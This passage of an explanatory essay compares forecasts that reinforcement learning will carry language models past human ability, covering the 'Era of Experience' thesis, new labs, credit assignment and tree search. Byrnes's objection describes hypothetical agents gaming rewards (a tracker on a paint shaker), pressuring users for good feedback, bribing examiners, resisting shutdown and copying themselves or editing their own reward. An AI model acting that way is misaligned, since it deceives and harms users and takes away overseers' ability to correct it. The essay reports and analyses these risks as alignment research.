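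Hassabis and Karpathy mean different things by Move 37. AlphaEvolve searches for better programs by having a language model propose changes and keeping those that score well, without retraining the model. Its matrix multiplication method may be as surprising as AlphaGo's Move 37, but it probably doesn't meet Karpathy's definition, which requires reinforcement learning to have produced the discovery.

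The Wall Street Journal made a bolder claim in August 2026, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad. The Journal's article marking the tenth anniversary described inventions of this non-human kind as now common in fields from medicine to engineering and programming. El Balad's account gives no individual example or count to support the claim, and it mistakes 37 for a position on the board.

### The forecasts side by side

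| Forecast | Mechanism | Domain | Date | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Growth in compute and better algorithms, with self-play or self-study once human text runs short | General intellectual work | AGI "strikingly plausible" by 2027; no date for the self-play step | Strong |
| Antonoglou, in Sequoia Capital's interview, about 2024 | Search improves the model's output, and the model learns to imitate the result | Digital work first, robots much later | Within five years, so by about 2029 | Strong in ambition, though he defines it by gains without human input |
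| Karpathy, January 2025 | Large-scale reinforcement learning on many varied problems | Open; one field would do | None | Weak at least |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | More RL compute on cheaply verified tasks, starting from a pretrained model | Theorem proving, then other pure reasoning tasks | About 60% by the end of 2027 for theorem proving | Weak for the dated claim, medium for the wider thesis |
| Hassabis, March and May 2026 | World models, search and planning, specialised tools | General, including science | Within four years or sooner | Strong |

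### Disagreements among the optimists

Aschenbrenner and Epoch AI both treat pretraining on human data as an asset. Epoch considers it a condition of success, since RL should work best where the model has already read a lot about the task. Antonoglou sees human data mainly as something that runs out. He values AlphaZero for opening up fields with too little human data, and even more for getting rid of AlphaGo's blind spots, so he calls it the better method, "full stop". David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and the RL pioneer Richard Sutton go further and expect experience to become the main source of learning.

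Karpathy has questioned the AlphaZero precedent because Go is a closed game with fixed rules, according to TBPN Digest's *Andrej Karpathy weighs in on whether LLMs are truly bitter lesson compliant* (2025). He also rejects the argument that animals learn from scratch. A baby zebra runs within minutes of birth, which it can't have learned by twitching its muscles at random, so evolution must have already done something like pretraining. He considers it an open question whether anyone can build a system that learns only from its own interaction with the world, and he thinks the attempt deserves serious funding.

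Much of this dispute comes from a difference between Go and language. When two players move at random in Go, one of them still wins, so AlphaGo Zero could learn from its first game. A random string of tokens is almost never a valid proof, so a language model that started from random weights would earn almost no rewards. Language models therefore almost have to start with some human data or with easy problems that get harder very gradually. AlphaGo Master's record suggests that such a start need not limit the model later.

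The forecasters also disagree about whether gains will spread beyond checkable tasks. Epoch AI expects them mostly to stay where results are easy to verify. Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments, expects training on a very large number of them to produce broad abilities. Antonoglou puts digital work ahead of robotics because a computer is a contained environment that developers control. But a contained environment makes attempts easy to repeat, not necessarily easy to score. An agent can book a thousand practice holidays in a simulated browser, and a program can confirm that each booking went through, but it is harder to check whether the traveller would have liked the hotel.

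Karpathy's account of progress since then fits Epoch's picture fairly well. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach's summary of his more recent views, describes the steepest gains in verifiable domains and uneven results elsewhere. Karpathy's example is a leading 2026 model that can restructure a 100,000-line code base but advises him to walk to a car wash 50 metres away, even though he needs to take the car there.

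Hassabis points to a case on the other side, DeepMind's AI co-scientist, in which several agents debate hypotheses and no program decides which one wins. In a validation study at Imperial College London, it arrived at the same hypothesis about antimicrobial resistance that researchers there had spent years developing and testing. That is evidence of useful reasoning in a field without easy verification. But the researchers already had the idea, so the result doesn't show a system surpassing them, and debate among agents is a way of using a trained model, not of training it.

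The dates in the table differ less than the capabilities they refer to. Epoch AI's 2027 forecast is for theorem proving, while Aschenbrenner's 2027 forecast is for nearly everything. Karpathy's ten-year forecast, as Willison points out, is for agents that could do the job of an employee or intern, which is more than most people mean by an agent.

The deeper disagreement is about what happens once models surpass the people they learned from. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* accepts that today's methods, including paid expert demonstrations and RL environments copied from human-built software, all depend on human skill. Above human level, AI has to produce data better than any that exists. Forethought expects this to slow progress but not stop it from accelerating, because it slows every stage by the same factor. Suppose three successive improvements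 would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If the lack of data doubles each of those times, they take 24, 12 and 6 months, and each improvement still takes half as long as the one before.

The conclusion depends on the delay from making better data staying constant. If better data gets harder to make at each level, so that the delay is first twofold, then fourfold, then eightfold, all three steps take 24 months and progress doesn't accelerate. Forethought's evidence that better data can be made at all is that RL already produces data of superhuman quality. This is easiest to believe where a program can check the results, so the dispute over speed is partly a dispute over whether gains will spread beyond such tasks.

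### Which forecasts could turn out wrong

Epoch AI's forecast about theorems can be tested because it sets a deadline, a time limit per problem and a human comparison. Its 60% probability can also be scored as part of a forecaster's record over many such predictions. But the comparison is with an individual mathematician's average success rate on arbitrary statements, and mathematicians specialise. If there were twenty fields of equal size, a specialist who could prove 60% of the statements in her own field and 5% in each of the others would average just under 8%. An AI that proved 20% everywhere would beat her average while being much worse than her in her own field. The forecast could thus come true without the AI passing the best humans in any field, which is what the weak form of the leap requires. It could also come true because of better pretraining or more time for the model to think,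 in which case it would be weak evidence about reinforcement learning.

Antonoglou expected systems to reach 50% on SWE-bench, a test in which a model has to fix real problems in open-source software, in one to three years and 90% in three to five. Models passed 50% on the Verified version, the one that laboratories usually report, within a year, sooner than he expected. Neither score would show an AlphaZero moment, since human programmers have already solved the problems in the test. His forecast of such a moment could in principle be tested by freezing all human input and adding compute, but he doesn't say how large the improvement must be, so a believer could count a very small one.

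Aschenbrenner's trend lines can be checked year by year. His headline claim that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible" is harder to grade, because a plausible event may not happen. If 2028 begins without AGI, critics can call the forecast wrong and defenders can say it described only a serious possibility. Hassabis's four-year forecast has a milder version of this problem, because he said only that AGI "could arrive" and the result depends on what he accepts as AGI. His requirement that a truly creative system invent a game as good as Go does rule out some easy claims of success.

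The prediction in Karpathy's January 2025 post can't be proven wrong, because it has no date and an expert can recognise secret brilliance only afterwards. The reported claim that such moves are now common has the same weakness. A commenter in the online discussion *What was so great about Move 37* complains that nobody had properly defined creativity before the Seoul match. Once Lee had lost, people concluded that AlphaGo must have whatever earlier programs had lacked, and they defined creativity by what AlphaGo had done. Forecasters can leave much less to argue about afterwards by naming the problem first, for example by predicting that a model trained by RL will settle a particular open conjecture by a particular year, with a method that specialists then use in their own papers.

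## What does the "era of experience" thesis argue?

*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, by Silver and Sutton, predicted in April 2025 that AI agents will become superhuman mainly by learning from what happens when they act. Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award with Andrew Barto for founding modern reinforcement learning. The paper, a chapter written for an MIT Press book, reports no experiments and gives no date beyond calling the change "imminent". But it makes the fullest case of any of these forecasts for why a system has to go beyond human data to surpass people.

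The forecast only partly supports the hopes for language models. Silver and Sutton count DeepSeek's R1 as an early sign that learning from experience works, but they expect the largest gains from agents that act in the world and learn from the results for months or years. Each has since founded a company to build such agents without starting from a large body of human text.

### The premises and the conclusion

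The argument goes roughly as follows.

1. Imitating people can make a system competent at a great many tasks, but probably can't make it superhuman at most of the important ones. A theorem that nobody has proved is not in anyone's writing.
2. In mathematics, programming and science, developers have nearly exhausted the human data that could still improve a strong model.
3. When people rate a system's answers, their judgement sets a ceiling, because the system can't learn a strategy that its raters undervalue.
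4. Rewards that come from the consequences of actions have no such ceiling. They also produce data that gets better as the agent does, which no fixed method of generating examples can do.
5. Agents can now run code and operate computers as people do, so they can collect such rewards outside games.

Silver and Sutton conclude that experience will become agents' main source of improvement, will far exceed human data in scale, and will enable agents to surpass people in many domains.

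The claim that human data is running out has the least support. "Welcome to the Era of Experience" says that progress from human data alone is "demonstrably slowing", but cites no measurement. The argument doesn't need this claim, because if imitation and human ratings can't take a system beyond human ability, more text of the same kind wouldn't help.

The premise about imitation is mostly right, but a system that copies many people can beat each of them if their mistakes differ. Suppose a hundred doctors each misread five out of a hundred X-rays, with the mistakes spread evenly. Every X-ray then has 95 correct readings, and a network that learns the majority reading makes no mistakes. This fails where people share a mistake, as in the AlphaZero chess positions where one of the world's best grandmasters initially found none of the right moves.

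### Four features of the new agents

Silver and Sutton expect these agents to differ from current language models in four ways, starting with how long they keep learning. A chatbot mostly deals with short episodes, and little carries over from one conversation to the next. The new agents would live in a continuous stream of experience, as animals do. For example, a health agent connected to a user's wearable devices could follow their sleep, activity and diet for many months and adjust its advice as trends appear. A science agent might spend years looking for a new material. Working over such long periods would let an agent accept short-term setbacks for later gains.

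How big a change the "era of experience" would be depends on what counts as learning. In a footnote, "Welcome to the Era of Experience" allows adaptation "by any means", including a model adapting to feedback within its context (the text it is currently processing). By that definition, a language model that reads an error message and fixes its code is already learning from experience, although its weights stay the same. A system that permanently improves itself over several years would be a much bigger change.

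The second difference is in what the agents can do and observe. Early language models took in and produced text, and learned to use software tools mostly from human examples. Newer ones increasingly learn from the results of running code, and prototypes can operate a computer through a screen and keyboard as people do. The paper extends this to agents that read environmental sensors, point a telescope remotely or control a robotic arm in a laboratory.

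The third is the grounded reward, a reward that comes from the consequences of an action and not from a person's advance judgement of it. The distinction isn't between humans and machines. If an expert reads a cake recipe and scores it, that is prejudgement. If somebody eats the cake and reports whether it was tasty, the reward is grounded, even though it is still one person's opinion. For other goals the examples are measurements:

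- For a user's health, resting heart rate, sleep duration and activity.
- For learning a language, exam results.
- For reducing global warming, observed levels of carbon dioxide.
- For a stronger material, tensile strength and stiffness as computed by a materials simulator.

The last example stretches the definition, because a simulator's output is a prediction. An agent could earn a high reward for a material that is strong only in the simulator.

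The fourth difference concerns reasoning. A language model that writes out a chain of thought can in principle carry out any algorithm, but Silver and Sutton think human language is very unlikely to be the best medium for it. They expect self-taught systems to find more efficient ones, perhaps using symbols or continuous quantities. An agent trained on human reasoning can also inherit its errors. If it had learned from the thinking of 5,000 years ago, it might explain a physical problem by spirits. With the thinking of 1,000 years ago it might appeal to God, and with that of 300 years ago, to Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each framework by testing ideas against the world.

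That history is good evidence that an agent needs experiments, but much weaker evidence that it needs a non-human way of thinking, because the people who overturned those frameworks reasoned in human language and mathematics.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes connecting reasoning with reality through a world model, a learned component that predicts the effects of the agent's actions. A health agent deciding whether to recommend a gym or a podcast would predict the user's heart rate and sleep after each recommendation, choose one, and correct the model using the measured results. The model would do for the agent what the rules of Go did for AlphaZero's search, but unlike the rules, it could be wrong.

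### A reward that users can adjust

An agent that maximises one measured quantity would make a poor general assistant, because users want different things. Silver and Sutton therefore sketch a reward with two levels. A neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and outputs a single number. The agent learns to maximise this number at the lower level, and user feedback changes how the network computes it at the upper level.

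Suppose a user asks the agent to improve their fitness. With invented weights, the network might start with

reward = 0.5 × (fall in resting heart rate, in beats per minute) + 0.3 × (extra hours of sleep) + 0.2 × (extra steps a day, in thousands).

The agent persuades the user to go running at five in the morning. After a month, the user's heart rate is down by 2, and the user sleeps one hour less a night and takes 4,000 more steps a day. The reward is 1.0 − 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.5, so the agent continues. When the user reports being exhausted, the upper level raises the weight on sleep from 0.3 to 2, which makes the reward for the same month 1.0 − 2.0 + 0.8 = −0.2. The agent now has a reason to try something else, such as running at lunchtime.

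This approach is attractive because a few reports from the user can steer learning from many automatic measurements. Silver and Sutton offer it as one possibility and don't test it.

The scheme partly restores the limit that human judgment places on performance. A user who distrusts an unfamiliar training plan can give it bad feedback in the first week, and the reward will then penalise a plan that would have worked by the third month. A defender could reply that this feedback is grounded too, because users report how they feel after acting on the advice. That holds if the user waits long enough for the consequences to show.

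### Does the human ceiling apply to RLVR?

The ceiling argument is a criticism of training on human preferences, the method used for InstructGPT. AlphaGo's Move 37 makes the argument plausible. Experts scoring each move as it was played would probably have marked Move 37 down, but the move looks good when judged by the game's final result.

Silver and Sutton call the ceiling "impenetrable", which is too strong, because people can often recognise a good answer that they could not have produced. A mathematician, for example, can check and reward a proof that she would never have found. The ceiling therefore depends on what raters can recognise, which is usually more than they can produce.

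RLVR uses no human raters, so a rater's taste doesn't limit the methods a model can learn. If the problem is to count the divisors of 360, the checking program rewards any method that arrives at 24, including one that nobody has thought of.

People still supply the problem, and often the stored answer. This does no harm in arithmetic, where the correct answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. In medicine or economics, a stored answer may be only what experts believed when someone wrote the question, and a model rewarded for matching it will learn their mistakes. A proof checker or a set of software tests needs no stored answer, so a model can earn a reward for proving a theorem that nobody has proved before.

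The paper associates RLVR with both the era of human data and the era of experience. It cites R1 as a success that came from replacing expert data with self-generated data, but it also lists fine-tuning a model to match the correct answer "as determined by human experts" among the methods of the human-data era. Both descriptions are fair if RLVR removes the limit on the methods a model can learn but not the limit on the range of questions it can learn from. If so, more RLVR could produce a leap in checkable fields, such as theorem proving, without long streams of experience, robotic arms or a new medium of thought. The paper's other proposals would matter mainly for the strong form of its claim, which includes work that no program can check.

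### What AlphaZero's record can support

AlphaZero is the paper's main precedent. Silver and Sutton write that it found fundamentally new strategies in chess and Go, and they describe its ability to improve with bigger networks, more games and longer thinking as "potentially unlimited". They acknowledge that such agents "did not leap the gap" from simulated problems with one precisely defined reward to open-ended problems with many vague rewards. In their account, researchers largely dropped the approach in favour of language models, which were competent at a far wider range of tasks.

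AlphaZero is therefore strong evidence that learning from consequences can take a system past every human when it has exact rules, an undisputed result, and as many games as its hardware can play. A health agent has no exact rules for the human body, its rewards arrive slowly, and it has to work out what the user means by "fitter".

A DeepMind system that cut the bill for cooling Google's data centres by 40% is the paper's closest example of reinforcement learning moving from simulated tasks with clear goals to real-world tasks with vague ones. The system worked on real machinery, but its goal could be measured with a meter, so it is weak evidence that reinforcement learning can handle vague goals.

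Silver and Sutton argue that two things have changed since AlphaZero. First, agents can now operate computers. In early 2025 these agents were prototypes, and they showed that agents can act in a wide range of settings, which is a smaller achievement than learning to be superhuman from acting in them. Second, RL can now solve "open-ended problems in rich reasoning spaces". They cite R1 and AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for formal mathematics, as examples. These systems have an enormous range of possible attempts to choose from, but in mathematics a program can still check whether an attempt succeeded.

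Neither development shows that an agent can become superhuman at a goal nobody can define precisely. For such goals, the thesis relies on measured signals as stand-ins. The paper lists many candidates, from profit and exam results to hunger and website visits, and predicts "no shortage" of them. The main difficulty is that an agent could raise any of these signals without giving people what they want, which is why the reward design has attracted the sharpest criticism.

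### Risks and safety benefits

Silver and Sutton expect personal assistants that adapt to their users over years, and agents that speed up scientific discovery by designing and running their own experiments. They also warn that agents may displace workers, and that agents that abandon human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. They add that an agent pursuing a long-term goal on its own gives people fewer chances to intervene, so it requires more trust.

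The paper then claims three safety benefits. First, an agent that keeps learning can adjust when hardware breaks or a pandemic changes how people live, and can notice when its behaviour distresses someone, while a system whose weights never change may not. Second, developers can gradually correct a bad reward. The paper's example is philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that is told to make paperclips and uses up the whole Earth to do so. With an adjustable reward, signs of human concern would change the AI's goal long before that. Third, physical experiments take time. Even a drug designed by AI needs trials in patients, and such delays may limit how fast AI can improve itself.

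The brake works only where progress depends on the physical world. An agent that improves software or proves theorems gets results in seconds, and RL has worked best so far in those fields. The other two benefits depend on the agent treating human concern as a reason to change course rather than as an obstacle. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that perfect alignment is not guaranteed, so the agent's goals may not match what people intended.

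### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who researches the alignment of RL agents, replied the same month in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees that powerful future AI will probably be RL agents that learn from experience, with more in common with AlphaZero's successor MuZero than with language models. But he argues that nobody knows how to write a reward that would make such an agent care about people, and that the two-level design doesn't change this.

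He begins with reward hacking. If the reward for fitness includes steps recorded on a wearable tracker, the agent can earn more by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker. The formula above would reward those false steps too, at 0.2 per thousand. If the reward depends on heart rate and real exercise, a sufficiently powerful agent could force the user to exercise and stop them from switching the agent off. An agent rewarded for raising a user's Spanish exam result in five years could bribe or threaten the examiner.

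Silver had discussed this kind of problem on DeepMind's podcast. He suggested that a system whose overall goal was human well-being would notice distress signals and change what it was optimising, though he did not claim to have the answers. Byrnes replies that the agent can then get more reward by manipulating the signals, for example by pressuring people to give good feedback. Adding an upper level that chooses what to optimise doesn't help either. If that level can choose any weighting of 100 measured signals, but a very capable agent would behave dangerously under every weighting, none of its choices will be safe.

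He also worries that the agent's learned goals may differ from its reward. An agent that plans ahead judges its plans with a learned value estimate, which can be wrong in new situations. Usually the actual reward corrects the estimate afterwards, but if the plan was to copy itself to another computer or edit its own reward, the correction comes too late. Reward and value can also differ harmlessly, as when people who don't want to become addicted refuse a drug that would feel very good.

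Developers have dealt with such failures by trial and error. When an RL agent in the boat-racing game *Coast Runners* learned to drive in circles and collect points while on fire, its developers could stop it and change the reward. Byrnes expects this approach to keep working, and to keep making money, until an agent plans well enough to foresee that its developers will try to stop it. He also argues that today's language models are a misleading guide to how an agent that learned everything from its own rewards would behave. Language models are fairly kind because pretraining makes them imitate people, most of whom are fairly kind, and such an agent would not inherit that kindness.

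He considers restricting agents to short-term rewards, which would make elaborate schemes pointless but would also remove the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton promise. He notes that other DeepMind researchers have developed a method, MONA, to stop agents from learning long-term strategies that people don't understand, whereas Silver and Sutton hope for such strategies. A plan that no human would have approved in advance could be another Move 37 or a way of cheating, and a reward based only on results can be equally high for both.

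Sutton replied on X by 25 April, and Byrnes answered him there. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton asks whether AIs that don't exist yet are threatening anyone, or whether people are projecting their fear of outsiders onto them. Byrnes points out that the paper predicts what future agents will do by reasoning about their algorithms, so others should be allowed to reason about the agents' motives in the same way.

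The objection is strong against the specific signals that Silver and Sutton name, because none of them is safe to maximise without limit, but it is less conclusive against adjustable rewards in general. Byrnes claims that every weighting is bad, but he supports this with examples and a challenge to propose a better one rather than a proof, and he thinks a solution probably exists. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he attributes part of the difficulty to developers writing RL rewards in code rather than natural language. The two-level design loosens that restriction by having a neural network interpret requests such as "help me learn Spanish", but he expects that cheating would continue in a different form under a learned reward.

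A commenter on Byrnes's post argued that reward hacking could instead delay the leap. AlphaZero became superhuman in games whose rewards it couldn't hack, but agents doing research or programming might learn to produce papers and code that merely look good. Progress would then stall until someone solved reward hacking. Byrnes answered that people can wait to give the reward until they are sure, for instance until a billion dollars is in their bank account and has passed a careful check. This would require algorithms that can learn from very rare rewards, and he says nobody has invented them yet. If he is right, reward hacking won't prevent the leap, and the dangerous agents will be those that have made the leap.

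### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver left DeepMind and in January 2026 became a director of Ineffable Intelligence, a London company. In April it raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation, Europe's largest-ever seed round, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* (Kahn, 2026). Sequoia Capital and Lightspeed Ventures led the round. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Sequoia partners Huang and Lin describe the planned system as a "superlearner" that would discover all knowledge through its own experience, from elementary motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs, without pretraining or imitation. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government investor in the company, also emphasises learning beyond human-generated data.

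This goes further than the 2025 paper, which promised to combine AlphaZero's ability to make discoveries with the breadth that language models get from human text. Both of its mathematical examples started with human data. Silver now compares human data to a fossil fuel that provided an incredible shortcut, and self-learning to a renewable source of energy. He made the comparison to WIRED, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*. He wants a superintelligence to discover new science, technology, and even forms of government for itself.

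Here the thesis conflicts most directly with the plan to scale RL on language models. If Silver is right, starting from human text will eventually hold a language model back, however much RL follows. The Go results don't settle this, since AlphaGo Master started from human games and still became superhuman. Random text almost never earns a reward, so a superlearner has to begin with tasks where random attempts sometimes succeed. That may be why the superlearner plan starts with motor skills, but nobody has shown how to get from there to mathematics or economics.

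Ineffable has so far announced new staff and a computing deal. *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) reported in June that the company would use Google's data centres and Nvidia's newest chips. Kahn's 7 September article names six senior hires, including Junhyuk Oh, who was among the first to use AI to discover new RL algorithms. It mentions no product, paper or experimental result, and the company declined to comment beyond confirming the hires.

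In July 2026 Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed left Keen Technologies, video-game programmer John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab in Toronto. They want to build an agent that keeps learning in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses, according to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*. Silver's company, by contrast, is buying access to data centres, so he and Sutton now disagree about compute as well.

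They also seem to disagree about simulation. Silver's company plans to use world models, which let an agent practise on predicted consequences. Sutton accepts world models as part of the agent, but he called the industry's turn to synthetic data "just a big mistake" in a podcast quoted in The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry’s fix for running out of data is ‘a big mistake’*. He argues that nobody can synthesise data about other people's minds and that any simulation of the physical world is "microscopic" beside the real thing. He and Javed's big world hypothesis holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's approximations go out of date and it has to keep updating them.

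Self-play also generates synthetic data, and it worked in Go because the rules describe the game completely. A proof checker similarly captures everything that determines whether a formal proof is valid. Sutton's objection is therefore weak in formal mathematics but much stronger in areas such as medicine or business, where a simulator leaves out most of the real world.

Sutton does see some value in language models, putting them at roughly a quarter of intelligence in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. In June he argued that generative AI imitates well but can't evaluate its own outputs, so it can't make real discoveries, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. RLVR partly avoids this problem because a program evaluates the outputs during training. His criticism still applies when a model works on a question without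 such a program and has to rely on its own judgement.

The public design behind the lab is older than the lab itself. In an August 2025 talk, Sutton described OaK (abstract in Amii's *The OaK Architecture*, 2025), an architecture for an agent in which every component learns continually and every weight has its own learning rate, which the agent also learns. The agent forms abstractions in five steps. It picks out a feature of its experience, makes bringing that feature about a subtask, learns a behaviour that does so, learns a model of the behaviour's results, and plans with that model. A robot might notice that an open door lets it reach new rooms, practise opening doors, and then plan a route through the building without planning each arm movement.

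An agent that learns this way for years also has to keep what it learned earlier, but neural networks tend to lose old skills when they train on new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton calls it "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm from his group that keeps resetting a few little-used parts of a network as it trains. That algorithm mainly addresses a related problem, in which a network gets worse at learning anything new after long training. The OaK abstract outlines how the agent's parts should fit together but reports no results from a complete agent.

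## Can the method work without a perfect simulator?

Sutton's complaint about simulators is part of a wider objection to the AlphaZero comparison, which is that Go gave DeepMind's programs advantages that most work doesn't offer. The rules of Go are an exact simulator that takes very little compute to run. Self-play supplies an opponent of equal strength, which keeps the difficulty right. Tree search gives the network a better move to imitate in every position, whereas RLVR has to train a whole chain of thought on one result.

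A perfect simulator let AlphaGo Zero play 4.9 million games in three days, using more than a trillion simulations. An agent that had to wait for a bank to process each transfer, or for a customer to answer each email, could not practise nearly that much.

Scoring was also automatic. Human players finish a game by agreeing on who controls which areas, and they play on if they disagree. Go programs use a variant of the rules called Tromp-Taylor, which lets a computer score any final position by counting, as Jang explains in *Eric Jang*, a May 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast.

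The objection that language models lack a simulator applies less to pure reasoning. When a model writes the next line of a proof, only the text changes at first. A computer can copy the text, go back three lines and try something else as exactly, and with as little computation, as it can take back a move in Go. The hard part is judging whether an unfinished proof is going well. An agent that works in other people's software, or with other people, does lack a simulator. Developers have made more progress on this problem than on judging unfinished proofs.

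### A better target at every move

Jang ran into the problem of credit assignment, or working out which actions deserve credit for a result, while rebuilding AlphaGo. His program played KataGo with the help of search, and he then trained it to imitate the winning side's moves. Its win rate climbed to about 50% and stayed there, and he needed weeks to understand why.

He explained why on the Dwarkesh Podcast, using the example of two evenly matched programs that play 100 games of 300 moves each. One of them wins 51. Suppose one of those wins came from a single unusually good move, and the program would have played every other move anyway. The winner made about 150 moves in each of its 51 wins, so training on them reinforces about 7,650 moves, and the program can learn from only one of them.

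Jang thinks millions of games would still yield some useful signal if the developer can discount the ordinary moves, which requires a good estimate of how well an average move would do from each position. Tree search removes the need to work out which move won the game, because it usually finds a better move for every position, in both won and lost games.

Search can also choose worse moves than the network would alone. If the programs always resign early, the value network trains on few finished boards and gets worse at evaluating them, and its errors then spread back up the search tree. Jang addresses this by making the programs play about one game in ten to the end. Search therefore depends on the simulator, whose exact rules eventually correct the value estimates.

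Better moves can also come from methods other than tree search. A program can't easily build a search tree in StarCraft, so Jang describes a substitute in which developers first use ordinary reinforcement learning to train a specialist to beat one fixed opponent. The main program then learns to imitate what the specialist would do in each position. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 also played without search, and it beat the reigning world champions in April 2019, although a single game involved roughly 20,000 decisions. It still had the game itself as a simulator, opponents of its own strength, and small rewards along the way. A system can apparently surpass very strong humans without search if it keeps these other advantages, which language models have only in part.

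### Supervision through a straw

In his October 2025 interview, Karpathy applied the credit problem to language models. After writing tens of thousands of tokens, the model has only a single verdict on the final answer to learn from. Karpathy described this training as "sucking supervision through a straw", a phrase the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, repeated to Jang.

The method can work without a perfect simulator because more attempts can make up for not knowing where the good step was. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a problem and half succeed, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +0.5 and each wrong one −0.5. A helpful step, such as testing a formula on a small case, appears in 30 of the correct attempts and 10 of the wrong ones, so its net push is (30 − 10) × 0.5 = +10. A pointless phrase appears in 40% of all attempts, whether or not they succeed. Its net push is zero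 on average, but chance will typically leave it two or three points above or below. With 10,000 attempts, the helpful step's push grows to +1,000, while the typical chance effect grows only to about 25.

This doesn't help much with steps the model almost never takes. AlphaGo's policy gave Move 37 a probability of 1 in 10,000. If a step is that unlikely and the developer runs 64 attempts per problem, it will turn up in about one batch in 156. Even then, the model learns from it only if the rest of that attempt succeeds. AlphaGo's search, by contrast, could return to a promising move repeatedly.

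Long chains of thought seem to contain a lot of padding. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes a 2025 study from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, in which 30% to 60% of the "thinking steps" of leading open models had minimal causal effect on their answers to benchmark math questions. Removing half of the steps barely hurt performance. This is the expected result if training rewards useful and useless steps alike, but the questions may also have been easy enough that the models didn't need to think for long.

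A language model could be trained with a value network that judges half-finished answers, as AlphaGo's judged board positions. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) tested such networks on reasoning tasks and found serious shortcomings. Because text is easy to rewind, its alternative method returns to an intermediate point in an answer, has the model write several new continuations from there, and uses their average result as the value of that point. If four of ten continuations succeed from the point before a step and eight of ten from the point after it, the step deserves credit. This method needs no trained judge, but it requires many extra attempts and works only where a program can check the final answer.

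### Why tree search fits language badly

Search is harder in language than in Go. A Go player can place a stone on at most 361 points, while a language model can continue a text in an enormous number of ways. The search in Go can also stop long before the end of the game because a value network estimates who will win, and nobody has a comparably reliable estimate of how a partial argument will turn out.

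The search rule also breaks down, because it assumes the search can visit the same move hundreds of times. Jang points out that if each "move" is a paragraph of reasoning, the model will almost never produce the same one twice. Almost every visit count is then 0 or 1, so there is nothing to average. Treating single tokens as moves restores the repeat visits but makes the search short-sighted. It may favour statements that are obvious and correct but don't help solve the problem.

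Patel mentions in the interview that DeepSeek tried tree search while developing R1 and dropped it. Jang also recalls attempts at Google in 2023 and 2024 to give reasoning a tree structure, but he thinks it is still unclear whether the approach works. He expects some form of looking ahead to return, and considers mathematics a better candidate than something like a business negotiation, because a mathematician can often see which lines of argument are promising and abandon the others.

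A reasoning model already does something like this when it writes that an approach has failed and tries another. People disagree more sharply about whether that counts as search.

### Graepel's argument and Duvenaud's reply

Thore Graepel, one of AlphaGo's main developers, left DeepMind in 2026 and argued in an essay for *MIT Technology Review* that language models don't reason. 机器之心's *AlphaGo核心作者：十年了，LLM还没学到那场棋局「神之一手」的精华* (2026) covers the essay and the argument that followed on X in detail.

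Graepel uses the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). AlphaGo's policy network provided the intuition, and search led it to play Move 37 against that intuition. On his account, a language model has only System 1. Chain of thought improves its results, especially in mathematics and programming, but the same next-token prediction produces both the reasoning steps and the answer, with no independent check. He therefore sees longer chains as extended intuition rather than deliberation.

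He lists three failings. A language model keeps no explicit, inspectable record of which hypotheses it is considering and how confident it is in each. It doesn't separate what it knows from how it uses that knowledge, since both are in the same weights. And its stated reasoning may be made up afterwards and not reflect how it reached the answer.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, replied that all three apply to people too, and asked whether he could reason by this standard. Graepel answered that people don't reason well unaided, but that pen and paper make them much better and following the scientific method makes them better still. Duvenaud suggested that giving language models similar tools would give them real reasoning by Graepel's own definition, and asked whether Graepel planned to do that.

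Duvenaud's reply is a strong answer to the claim that language models can't reason at all. If a person using a notebook counts as reasoning, then a model that writes code, runs it and records the results can't be ruled out because of what is in its weights. The reply doesn't settle whether people or models are reliable enough without such tools, which matters more to Graepel. Graepel asked another critic whether the models are reliable where nobody can verify their answers, and whether the critic would let one decide his medical treatment. The critic conceded that they weren't reliable enough yet, but blamed current RL methods rather than the design of language models.

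Graepel's account of Move 37 is accurate, but it separates search from intuition too sharply. AlphaGo's search relied partly on a value network, itself a form of intuition trained on the results of self-play. Graepel says that neither search nor intuition would have worked alone. RLVR also trains a reasoning model on results, so the model's habit of abandoning certain lines of argument may reflect which lines tended to fail. The model lacks a separate evaluator that can override its choices partway through an argument, though in some fields a proof checker or a set of tests can do this.

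As an alternative, he proposes limiting the language model to suggesting steps and operating tools. A separate judge would accept a claim only when the evidence supported it, and would score each step by how much uncertainty it removed. In October 2026 he launched a London company, Metis Reasoning, to build this. In its white paper, the company claims that some problems cannot be solved by any amount of scaling (Constantin, 2026, *Metis Reasoning*). He therefore has a commercial interest in that claim, as the laboratories betting on scaling do in the opposite one.

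### Replication training

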